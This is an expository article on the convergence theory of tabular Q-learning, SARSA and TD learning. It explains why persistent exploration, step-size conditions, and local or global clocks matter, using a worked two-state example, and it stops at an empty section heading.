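# Persistent exploration and the convergence of reinforcement-learning updates: when every state-action pair is visited often enough

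## What is being learned, and when do we say that it has converged?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent, or learner) improves its decisions by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Its classic methods keep a table of estimates, one for each action available in each situation, or state, and correct one estimate after every step of experience. The best known of these methods is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. An estimate changes only when the learner tries the corresponding action, so the learner has to keep trying actions that currently look bad. This is called exploration. Exploration is *persistent* if, in every state, the learner always chooses each action with at least some fixed probability c, greater than zero. To determine whether a given amount of exploration is enough for the table to converge, we need to define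 exactly what it should converge to and in what sense.

### The decision process and its optimal values

The usual model of the environment is a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a) and gives an average reward of r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state together with one of its actions is a *state-action pair*, and the table has one entry per pair. A *transition* is one step of experience, consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state.

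A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. We compare policies by adding up their expected rewards, weighting the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, this sum is at most H = 1/(1−γ). H is called the *effective horizon* and is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

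The value Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the learner takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The optimal value Q\*(s,a) is the largest that any policy can achieve. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a single deterministic policy achieves it for all pairs. Q-learning aims at Q\* because a learner that knows Q\* can find this policy without knowing the probabilities P, by choosing the action with the largest Q\* value in each state.

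The optimal values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, one line for each pair:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\cdot\Big(\text{average over next states } s' \text{ of } \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big).$$

The value of a state-action pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states with their probabilities P(s′|s,a) as weights.

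The rest of this section uses a small example with two states, A and B. In each state the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying in B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so 1 on average. Every other action gives a reward of 0, and γ = ½. The best plan is to get to B and stay there. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so Q\*(B, stay) = 2. Moving from A to B is worth half of that, so Q\*(A, move) = 1. Staying in A for one step and then moving to B is worth ½, as is leaving B and coming straight back, so Q\*(A, stay) = Q\*(B, move) = ½.

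### Why one full sweep shrinks the largest error

Suppose for a moment that P and r are known. Take any table Q, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and write down the results as a new table. This operation is the *Bellman operator*, T, and Q\* is the one table that it leaves unchanged. Applying T to every entry at once is a full sweep. Starting from a table of zeros, the example goes like this:

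| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q\* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The largest error halves with each sweep, matching the discount factor of ½. Individual entries may not improve as steadily. The entry for moving out of A is wrong by 1 both before and after the first sweep, because its update uses the entries for B, which were all zero when the sweep began.

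The general argument is short. Take any two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and compare the new values that T assigns to one pair. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel. What remains is γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the two maxima. The maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching items, and an average cannot exceed the largest thing averaged. So

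$$\|TQ_1 - TQ_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q_1 - Q_2\|_\infty,$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest absolute entry. A map with this property is a *contraction*. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write out the corresponding steps line by line for the operator of a single fixed policy, and then use Banach's fixed-point theorem, by which a contraction has exactly one fixed point and repeated application leads to it from any start.

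Setting Q₂ = Q\* shows that the largest error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the initial one, which is why the error shrinks in the example. Chen and colleagues use this to show that bringing the error below a target ξ takes at most H·ln(initial error/ξ) sweeps. Reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes at most 47 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 10, and at most 691 with γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 100. This bound does not depend on the size of the table, though the work in each sweep does.

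### Learning from single transitions

A learner without P and r cannot sweep. It can only act, see what happens and adjust. After a transition from s by action a, with reward r and next state s′, Q-learning changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The expression r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the *target*. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that the update closes.

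SARSA has the same form, but its target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next. It is named after the quantities in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. It is a standard method in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Temporal-difference (TD) evaluation* is simpler because it keeps only one number per state, V(s), which estimates the value of following a given policy from there. It moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

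The Q-learning and SARSA targets differ when the learner's next action is not the one with the highest value in the table. Suppose the table has its values from the end of sweep 2, and the learner moves from A to B and then, exploring, moves straight back. The Q-learning target for (A, move) is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, because it uses the value of staying, the better action in B, even though the learner moved. The SARSA target is ½ × 0 = 0, because it uses the value of the action the learner took. With α = 0.1, Q-learning raises the entry from 0.5 to 0.525 and SARSA lowers it to 0.45.

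Both updates are correct, because the two rules estimate different things. The *behaviour policy* chooses actions during learning, and it may differ from the policy whose values the learner is estimating. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy whatever the behaviour ("off-policy" learning), whereas SARSA estimates the values of the behaviour policy itself, including the effects of its exploratory mistakes ("on-policy" learning). Suppose that the behaviour policy in the example always decides between staying and moving by a coin toss. If both rules converge, Q-learning ends at 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5 for the four pairs, in the order of the table above, and SARSA, on the same experience, ends at 0.125, 0.375, 1.375 and 0.125. If the behaviour policy also changes with the estimates, as it usually does in practice, the values that SARSA estimates change too. *Convergence Results for Single-Step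 On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) covers on-policy rules of this kind.

All three rules are cases of *stochastic approximation*, the method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 for solving an equation by small repeated corrections when one can observe its terms only with noise. Here the equation is Bellman's. For a given table and a given pair, the Q-learning target is right on average: its mean over possible rewards and next states is exactly the entry that a full sweep would have written. So the update amounts to

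$$\text{new entry} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old entry} + \alpha\,\big[(TQ)(s,a) + \text{noise}\big].$$

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, used this similarity to sweeps to prove that both TD learning and Q-learning converge. The contraction carries over in a weaker form. If we ignore noise, the updated entry's error is at most (1−α) times its old error plus αγ times the largest error in the table. When an entry has the largest error, an update therefore reduces that error to at most 1 − α(1−γ) times its old value, but this happens only when the learner visits the entry.

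An agent learning from experience updates only the entry for the state-action pair it has just visited. The other entries do not change, so their errors do not shrink. The literature calls this *asynchronous* updating. In *synchronous* updating, a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every pair at every step. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2021) note in *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that updating each of d entries N times on average, one at a time, takes dN steps. An uneven behaviour policy leaves some entries with far fewer than N updates. The convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore requires infinitely many visits to every pair.

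### Constant and shrinking steps, local and global clocks

When rewards are noisy, a larger step size α learns faster but leaves a larger error. Suppose the policy is "always stay" and TD evaluation estimates the value of B, starting from 0 when the true value is 2. The target at each visit is a reward of 0 or 2, decided by a coin toss, plus half the current estimate. With a constant step size of 0.1, the average error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1 × ½ = 0.95 per visit, but the random rewards keep the estimate fluctuating. The mean squared error starts at 4, falls to about 0.60 after 20 visits and 0.11 after 60, and then levels off at about 0.10, which is a typical error of 0.32. A step size of 0.01 reduces the typical error to 0.10, but removing 99% of the initial average error then takes 919 visits instead of 90.

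A shrinking step size avoids the choice, at least in the limit. The *Robbins-Monro conditions* set how fast it may shrink. For each entry, the step sizes applied to it must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The step sizes 1, ½, ⅓, … satisfy both conditions, since their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. In a theorem from *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the finite sum of squares keeps the estimates bounded, and adding the infinite sum makes them converge to the solution. A constant step size fails the condition on squares.

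Constant steps are still useful in some settings. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, there is no noise to average out, so a constant step does not reduce accuracy in the limit. If one fixes the number of updates in advance, one can choose a constant small enough for the desired accuracy. For synchronous Q-learning, Chen and colleagues find that a well-chosen constant and a suitably scaled shrinking schedule need the same order of samples.

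With a table, we must also choose which count determines the step size. A *global clock* counts all the steps the learner has taken, while a *local clock* counts only visits to the pair being updated. Suppose the step size is 1/n, where n is the clock's count, and the learner reaches a rare pair for the tenth time at step 1,000. The update has a weight of 1/1000 under the global clock and 1/10 under the local clock, which gives the tenth visit to a common pair the same weight.

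Convergence theorems are simpler with a local clock. Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove that TD learning converges with a local clock under the Robbins-Monro conditions, provided that every state can be reached from every other. With a global clock they also require that the step sizes never increase. Recent algorithms often use visit counts directly in the step size. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026), which maximises average rather than discounted reward, compensates for uneven visiting in its asynchronous algorithms by dividing a constant by the number of visits plus an offset. Scaling the step size can give a similar effect with a global clock. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and $Q$-Learning* (2020) uses the step size h/(t+t₀), where h has to grow in inverse proportion to the fraction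 of time spent on the least-visited entries, so one must know that fraction to choose h.

A learner that sees only some features of its state cannot count its visits to each state when several states share the same features, because it cannot tell them apart. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) states that, to the authors' knowledge, count-based step sizes had not been used successfully in that setting.

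### Four senses of "converges"

Theorems about these rules use the word in several senses, and a result in one sense may be no help with another.

*Almost sure* convergence means that, with probability one, the table in a single run approaches its limit and stays near it. The classic theorems prove this kind of convergence, which puts no bound on how long the table takes to get close. For example, TD evaluation of one state that always leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9 and step size 1/n at the nth visit, converges almost surely, but its average error falls only like n^(−0.1). Reducing that error to a tenth of its initial value takes about five billion visits.

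Convergence *in mean square* means that the squared error, averaged over all possible runs, goes to zero. It does not imply almost sure convergence. For example, if the errors are independent from step to step, and the error at step n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, then the mean squared error is 1/n, which goes to zero. But the sum of those probabilities is infinite, so with probability one the error returns to 1 infinitely often. For tabular Q-learning, almost sure convergence does imply convergence in mean square if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first estimates between 0 and H, because all later estimates then stay between 0 and H and the errors are bounded.

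*Linear* convergence, also called geometric, is a statement about speed. The error shrinks by at least a fixed factor below one over each fixed number of steps, so that it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Full sweeps converge linearly, with factor γ per sweep. Convergence that is linear *down to a noise floor* is what the constant step size produced above:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty^2 \le C\rho^t + \text{floor}, \qquad \rho < 1,$$

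where C is a constant that depends on the start. The floor is roughly proportional to α when α is small, and a smaller α pushes ρ closer to one. A claim that Q-learning "converges linearly" with a constant step and random targets is nearly always a claim of this sort. Strictly speaking the estimates do not converge at all. They end up fluctuating around the answer.

Results on how much data learning needs give another kind of guarantee, that after T steps every entry is within ξ of Q\* with probability at least 1−δ. Since the error never exceeds H, this also gives a bound on the average error.

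### Estimates that converge and behaviour that does not

All of this concerns the entries in the table, not the decisions the learner makes with them. A policy is *greedy* for a table if it always takes the action with the largest entry in the current state. Belomestny and colleagues cite the standard result that if every entry is within ξ of Q\*, the greedy policy's value is at most 2ξ/(1−γ) below the optimal value in any state. For γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.1, that allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100. When the horizon is long, a table with small errors can therefore still permit rather poor decisions.

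The greedy policy often performs much better than the bound guarantees, because it depends only on which action has the largest estimate in each state. In the example, the best action beats the other by 0.5 in A and by 1.5 in B. Once every error is below 0.25, half the smaller gap, the greedy policy is optimal and later corrections cannot change it. It was in fact already optimal after the second sweep, with errors of 0.5. A noise floor may be harmless for the same reason, but where two actions are nearly equal in value, it may keep the greedy choice switching between them. If they are exactly equal, the choice can switch forever even as the estimates converge, but the policy is no worse for it.

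The behaviour policy can also stay bad while the Q-table becomes exact. In the example, a Q-learner that stays or moves with equal probability will learn Q\* exactly, given suitable step sizes. But it will spend half its time in A and collect an average reward of 0.25 per step, when staying in B would bring 1.

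## Why must every state-action pair be visited again and again?

A single visit to a state-action pair rarely makes its table entry correct. Rewards and next states are usually random, so one sample is a poor estimate of an average. The target also includes another table entry, which may still be wrong. In the two-state example, only staying in B gives a reward. Suppose a learner starts with a table of zeros and moves from A to B before it has tried staying there. Its target for (A, move) is 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, although the true value is 1. Repeating the move leaves the entry at 0 until the learner has tried staying in B. After that, it must return to A and move again, now with a better target, and keep doing so for as long as the entry for staying in B keeps changing.

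### The classical theorem

Watkins outlined a convergence proof for Q-learning in his 1989 thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, worked it out in detail. In its modern form the theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process with γ below 1, and the table has a separate entry for every state-action pair.
- Rewards are bounded, or at least have a finite variance.
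- The learner visits every pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … at its successive visits lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions (an infinite sum, but a finite sum of squares).

Then, whatever the starting table, Q(s,a) converges to Q\*(s,a) for every pair with probability one.

Strictly speaking, the assumption about visits is redundant. As Tsitsiklis (1994) points out in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, the step-size conditions already imply infinitely many visits, because finitely many step sizes of at most 1 cannot add up to infinity. The assumption is still useful to state separately because people usually fix the step-size schedule in advance, such as 1/n at the nth visit to a pair, and then the conditions can fail only if some pair is visited only finitely many times. The theorem does not require the visits to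 follow a particular order or be spread evenly, or the learner to choose good actions while learning.

Watkins and Dayan proved the result with an imaginary card game. Each card records one transition that the learner has experienced, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To play action a in state s, the player goes down the stack to the first card for that pair. With probability α, the step size of the update made from that transition, the player accepts the card, collects its reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below it. Otherwise the player looks further down for another card for the same pair. If there are none left, the player collects the initial estimate for the pair and the game ends. The optimal values of this game equal the learner's current estimates. As the stack grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment, provided that every pair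 has enough cards to keep the player from reaching the bottom.

This construction is specific to Q-learning. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, whose journal paper appeared in 1994, instead derived the result from a general theorem on stochastic approximation. Tsitsiklis independently took a similar route with weaker assumptions. His proof allows unbounded rewards, lets parallel processors use outdated entries, and covers some undiscounted problems.

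For exploration, Tsitsiklis's most important change is to let past experience influence which state-action pair the learner updates. According to Tsitsiklis, the proof by Watkins and Dayan implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance, including the step sizes of zero for pairs the learner does not visit. That excludes almost every practical learner, because past experience influences where it goes next. Tsitsiklis requires only that the learner choose which entry to update, and the step size, before it sees the outcome.

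Existing stochastic approximation theory did not directly prove that Q-learning converges. Its standard proofs show that each update reduces a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance, on average, but the Bellman operator is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error. Another established method approximates the noisy updates by a differential equation, but for Q-learning it would have required every state-action pair to have a well-defined long-run frequency. Tsitsiklis avoided this by adapting a convergence argument for parallel computers that update parts of a solution at irregular times.

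### What the two step-size conditions do

After n visits to a pair, its entry is a weighted average of the starting value and all the targets so far:

$$Q_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i)\,Q_0 \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)\;\text{target}_i.$$

Each estimate is a weighted average of its starting value and the targets seen so far, and each update with step size α multiplies the existing weights by 1−α. Since 1−α is at most e^(−α), the weight on the starting value is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the step sizes. If S is infinite, this weight goes to zero. If S is finite and every step size is below 1, some weight remains on the starting value forever. The same holds for every early target, which matters because early targets are computed from estimates that are still wrong.

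The condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum limits the effect of noise. If the noise in each target has variance σ², the noise from visit m onwards contributes a variance of at most σ² times the sum of the squared step sizes from m onwards. Because the full sum is finite, this bound shrinks to zero as m grows.

To see both effects, suppose that γ = 0, so that the correct entry is just the average reward, and that the rewards have variance 1. After 1,000 visits, four schedules give the following:

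| Step size at visit n | Sum of steps | Sum of squares | Weight left on starting value | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n+1) | infinite | finite | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1/(n+1)² | finite | finite | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1/√(n+1) | infinite | infinite | practically 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | practically 0 | 0.23 |

With steps of 1/(n+1)², half of the starting value remains after a thousand visits, and even after a billion. With a constant step, the random error never falls below about 0.23. Steps of 1/√(n+1) violate the condition on squares, but their random error still slowly shrinks, and the entry converges if the noise is bounded. The condition on squares is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

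The finite sum of squared step sizes is also why the theorem can guarantee convergence in a single run, rather than only on average over runs. Suppose the step sizes are 1/(n+1), the noise has variance 1, and we sum step size times noise from some visit onwards. By a standard inequality for such sums, the chance that the running total ever strays more than 0.1 from zero is at most 10% if the sum starts after visit 1,000, and at most 0.1% if it starts after visit 100,000. Because each bound covers all later visits at once, it is strong enough for almost sure convergence.

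### How the proof works

Tsitsiklis's proof for discounted problems first shows that the errors are bounded, then that the effect of the noise goes to zero, and finally that the bound on the errors keeps shrinking.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a table that starts between 0 and H stays there. With unbounded rewards, proving that the table stays bounded takes more work. The random next state adds noise to each target, and this noise can be as large as the table's entries. If the entries could grow without limit, so could the noise, and it might not average out.

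To prove that the table of value estimates stays bounded, Tsitsiklis supposes that it grows without limit. He compares the table with a ceiling, which he raises only when some entry exceeds it by more than a fixed percentage. Relative to the ceiling, the noise has bounded variance, so its accumulated effect eventually stays below that percentage. The contraction then keeps every entry within the margin, so the ceiling never rises again, which contradicts the supposition.

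For the noise, take one pair and keep a separate total W that starts at zero and receives only the noise:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\cdot\text{noise}.$$

The noise is zero on average, given everything that happened before the update. Together with the step-size conditions, this makes W go to zero with probability one. Belomestny and colleagues give a compact modern proof for the case in which a simulator updates every pair each time. They first show that the unweighted sum of step size times noise converges. They then show that the weights in W, which lie between 0 and 1 and rise steadily from older to newer noise, do not prevent this. W also stays small if it is reset to zero at a late enough time, and the last part of the proof uses this reset version.

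Now suppose that from some time on no error in the table exceeds D. By the contraction, the noise-free part of every target is then within γD of the correct value. Ignoring noise, the error of a given entry is therefore at most

$$Y = \gamma D + (1-\gamma)\,D\prod_i (1-\alpha_i),$$

where the product runs over the visits to that pair since the chosen time. The actual error is at most Y plus the size of W. Choose a small number η such that γ(1+2η) is still below 1, and start late enough for W to stay below γηD. As the visits accumulate, the product goes to zero and Y comes down to γD. Eventually the error of this entry is below γ(1+2η)D and remains there.

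Every other entry also falls below the new bound, each at its own rate. Since there are finitely many entries, all of them are eventually below it. The same argument then applies with γ(1+2η)D in place of D, and repeating it drives the bound to zero.

If the learner stops visiting a pair, the product for that pair stops shrinking, normally at a number above zero, and Y never comes down to γD. The target for one pair may use the entry of any other, so the next round of the proof can't begin until every pair is below the new bound, and a single neglected pair can block it for the whole table.

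### What happens to a neglected entry

A Q-table entry that the learner never updates keeps its starting value. One that it updates only a few times stays at a weighted average of the starting value and the noisy targets. Either could equal Q\* by luck. A few visits can be enough when outcomes are deterministic and the step size is 1. When outcomes are random, no learning method can be sure of finding an average from finitely many samples, so Q-learning is not the only method that needs endless visits.

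Neglecting one state-action pair can also make the entries for other pairs wrong. Suppose the learner in the two-state example stays in B just once, receives the reward of 2 and, with a step size of 0.3, raises that entry from 0 to 0.6. If it never stays in B again but keeps visiting the other three pairs, their entries converge to the wrong values. The entry for moving from A to B tends to 0.3 instead of 1, and the remaining two tend to 0.15 instead of 0.5. These values would be correct in a different environment, where staying in B ends the run with a single reward of 0.6.

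If the learner had never stayed in B, every target would have been 0, so the table of zeros would never have changed and all four entries would have remained wrong.

*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gives an even simpler counterexample. Every state has one action, every reward is 1 and γ = 0. The correct value is therefore 1 everywhere, the targets contain no noise, and no entry depends on any other, so the example isolates the effect of missing visits. Suppose the learner starts in a set of states that it cannot leave, so it never reaches the states outside. If the table entry for one of those states starts at 0, that entry never changes, and the largest error in the table is at least 1 at every step, whatever the step sizes.

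Nanda and Chen also describe the failure in terms of *transient* states, which a run may visit at first but eventually stops visiting. Suppose that the learner starts in such a state, passes through it three times with step sizes ½, ⅓ and ¼, and then leaves for good. The entry goes from 0 to ½, ⅔ and ¾, and stays there, short of the correct value of 1. A step size of 1 on the first visit would have made it exactly right, but only because this example has neither noise nor discounted future values. If the learner instead starts where it can never reach the state, the entry stays at 0 whatever the step sizes.

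The same reasoning applies when there are several actions. If no policy can lead from one state to another, a learner that starts in the first can visit only the states reachable from it and never sees the second. A learner can therefore learn the whole table in one unbroken run from any starting state only if every state is reachable from every other under some policy. An environment with this property is called *communicating*. The property would not be needed if a simulator could sample any pair, or if the learner regularly restarted in different states.

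The theorem does not distinguish between these two failures, but they differ in how much they matter. In Nanda and Chen's example, the wrong entries describe states the learner will never return to, so they do not affect its decisions unless someone restarts it elsewhere. In the two-state example, the learner keeps returning to B and never tries the only action that yields a reward.

### Why every possible next state also recurs

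The theorem requires infinitely many visits to each state-action pair but needs no separate condition on next states, because each visit to (s,a) draws the next state afresh from P(·|s,a). If a particular next state has probability p > 0, the chance that it fails to appear in the next m visits is (1−p)^m, however many visits have already taken place. This chance goes to zero as m grows, so with probability one the state appears infinitely often. By the law of large numbers, the share of visits that lead to it also tends to p, so the targets reflect the possible outcomes in the right proportions.

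If a next state follows the pair with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that it has not appeared after 1,000 visits to the pair, and a 0.7% chance that it has not appeared after 5,000. Until it appears, it has no effect on the pair's entry, even if it is worth more than all the other next states together.

The argument fails if the learner uses the outcome to decide whether to update, so Tsitsiklis rules this out. Suppose a learner in B updates after staying only if the reward is 2, not if it is 0. It still visits the pair infinitely often, and its step sizes can satisfy both conditions, but its entry converges to the solution of Q = 2 + ½Q, which is 4, twice the correct value.

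If the learner keeps visiting a state-action pair, the environment's randomness repeatedly brings it to every possible next state, but this does not ensure that the learner tries every action in those states.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no rate, and the rate one can extract from its proof is far too pessimistic. For example, with γ = ½, η = 0.05 and a step size of 1/(n+1) at the nth visit, each round of the proof multiplies the error bound by 0.55. To complete a round, the product in Y must fall to 0.05, which requires the total number of visits to the pair to grow twentyfold.

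Reducing the error to a twentieth takes six such rounds, or about 64 million visits to each pair, even if the noise never delays a round. A learner that stays in B reduces the average error of that entry to a twentieth in about 500 visits. Tsitsiklis left the speed of convergence for further research. He also noted that Q-learning uses its experience inefficiently, since it uses each transition only once.

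The theorem also does not explain how the visits come about. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024) observe in *Recent Advances in Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* that the Q-learning rule does not specify how to choose the next action. They add that authors often assume, without saying so, that every state can be reached from every other under every policy. Checking this is probably NP-hard, by their account, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

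Their own remedy is to run one copy of the process for each action, which that copy always takes. They then need to check only that each action, used in every state, connects all the states. This is easy to do, but it rules out some very simple environments. In the two-state example, a copy that always stays never leaves its starting state. Yet a single learner that tosses a coin between staying and moving visits all four state-action pairs infinitely often, so the assumption about every policy is also stronger than the theorem requires.

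The "infinitely often" condition allows extremely rare visits. Suppose a learner visits some pair only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million steps it has updated that entry six times, and after a billion steps nine times. With step sizes of 1/n on a local clock, the theorem still applies and the entry converges to Q\*. On a global clock, that entry's step sizes add up to only 1/9, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

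## What does a positive long-run frequency add to visiting infinitely often?

When the step size follows a global clock, an entry can receive infinitely many updates and still settle on a wrong value. A positive long-run frequency prevents this if the step sizes never increase.

### Four conditions on visits

Let n(t) be the number of times the learner visits a given pair in its first t steps. Convergence proofs for Q-learning and related methods mostly use one of four conditions on n(t):

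| Condition | Definition | A pattern of visits that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often | n(t) grows without limit | Steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
| Positive lower limit | lim inf n(t)/t > 0 | Every step in one block, every second step in the next, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last |
| Limiting frequency | n(t)/t tends to a positive number | Each step with probability 0.1, independently |
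| Bounded gaps | At least one visit in every L consecutive steps | Every tenth step |

A positive lower limit means that, for some fixed ρ > 0, n(t) is at least ρt from some step onwards. Karandikar and Vidyasagar point out that a limiting frequency implies a positive lower limit, which implies infinitely many visits. Bounded gaps also imply a positive lower limit, because a learner that visits the pair at least once in every L steps has n(t) ≥ t/L − 1.

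Bounded gaps between visits and a limiting frequency do not imply each other. If the learner visits the pair with probability 0.1 at every step, the share of visits tends to 0.1. But there is always a 0.003% chance that the next 100 steps contain no visit, so with probability one, gaps of this and every other length keep occurring. In the pattern of doubling blocks, the learner never goes more than two steps without a visit, yet the share of visits swings between 2/3 and 5/6 forever.

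Since random behaviour rarely has strictly bounded gaps between visits, some analyses use a probabilistic version of the condition. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, describe it as a cover-time condition, meaning that the learner is expected to visit every pair at least once within a fixed period. If, whatever has happened so far, the learner has a chance of at least p > 0 of visiting a pair during the next L steps, then by the law of large numbers the lower limit of that pair's visit frequency is at least p/L.

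A limiting frequency arises when the behaviour policy is fixed, takes every action with positive probability, and can lead from any state to any other. The learner's path is then a Markov chain, and the share of visits to each state-action pair converges to its stationary probability. Lee and colleagues simplify further by treating each transition as an independent draw in which every pair has a fixed positive probability.

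Some results require each state-action pair's visit frequency to converge to a positive limit. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from experience and solve the Bellman equation for those estimates. They show that the error in the solution, multiplied by √t, approaches a normal distribution, and give a formula for its variance. Each pair's contribution to this variance is inversely proportional to its long-run frequency.

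A positive lower limit on a pair's frequency would not be enough for such a formula. Suppose γ = 0 and the rewards for a pair have variance 1, so the estimate is the average of n(t) rewards and has variance 1/n(t). Multiplying this variance by t gives t/n(t), which tends to 10 if the pair's frequency tends to 0.1. In the pattern of doubling blocks, t/n(t) keeps swinging between 1.2 and 1.5 and has no limit.

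### With a local clock, the visits can be as rare as one likes

With a local clock, an entry that is visited infinitely often uses every step size in the sequence, however far apart the visits are. In their analysis of intermittent updating, Karandikar and Vidyasagar therefore assume only that the visit count n(t) grows without limit when the clock is local.

A positive frequency still helps, because it makes the number of visits grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a result stated in visits can be restated in steps. A learner that visits a pair at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on has made only 29 visits after a billion steps. If γ = 0, the rewards have variance 1 and the step size is 1/k at the kth visit, the typical error is 0.19. A pair that takes up 1% of the steps has ten million visits after a billion steps and a typical error of 0.0003.

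### With a global clock, they cannot

Practitioners mostly use a global clock. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, note that Sutton and Barto's textbook does not use a local clock. But a global schedule can satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions as a whole even when the step sizes applied to a particular entry do not.

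Suppose that the step size at step t is 1/t, and the learner visits a pair only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The schedule satisfies the Robbins-Monro conditions, and the visits never stop. But the step sizes applied to the entry are ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which sum to 1. The weight that remains on the starting value is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

After ten visits, at step 1,024, the starting value's weight is 28.9%, and all later visits together reduce it by less than 0.03 percentage points. The first target also keeps a weight of 28.9%, and the second and third keep 19% and 11%. The starting value and these three targets therefore make up 88% of the entry forever.

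If γ = 0, every reward is 1 and the initial value is 0, the entry tends to 0.71 instead of 1. If the rewards are random with variance 1, the entry also keeps a typical random error of 0.37, because the later rewards have too little weight to average it out. When γ is above zero, the early targets also contain the early errors of other entries.

### Why a positive share of visits is enough

Suppose that, from some step onwards, the number of visits to a pair satisfies n(t) ≥ ρt for some ρ > 0, and that the global step sizes α₁, α₂, … never increase and satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Then the step sizes applied to the pair also satisfy those conditions.

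Choose a whole number L that is at least 1/ρ. For large k, the learner has made at least ρkL ≥ k visits by step kL, so the kth visit comes no later than step kL. Because the step sizes never increase, the one applied at the kth visit is at least α_{kL}. For the same reason, L·α_{kL} is at least the sum of the next L step sizes, from α_{kL+1} to α_{kL+L}. Adding over all k from some large K onwards gives

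$$\sum_{k\ge K} (\text{step size at the } k\text{th visit}) \;\ge\; \sum_{k\ge K}\alpha_{kL} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t>KL}\alpha_t \;=\; \infty.$$

The condition on squares holds however often the pair is visited, because the squared step sizes used for that pair are some of the terms of a finite sum.

Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove a similar lemma, but they assume that the frequency of visits has a limit. They divide time into blocks of doubling length and use the limit to show that each late block contains at least half the visits that the limiting frequency predicts. The argument above compares the total number of visits with the total time, so it only needs the frequency to have a positive lower limit. Both arguments require non-increasing step sizes only from some point onwards.

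Even when a pair's step sizes sum to infinity, its starting value can take a very long time to fade. If the step size is 1/t and the learner visits the pair at every hundredth step, 91% of the starting value remains after a million steps and 85% after a billion. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and $Q$-Learning* avoids this by using a large enough constant in the numerator of the step size.

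### How far the share can fall

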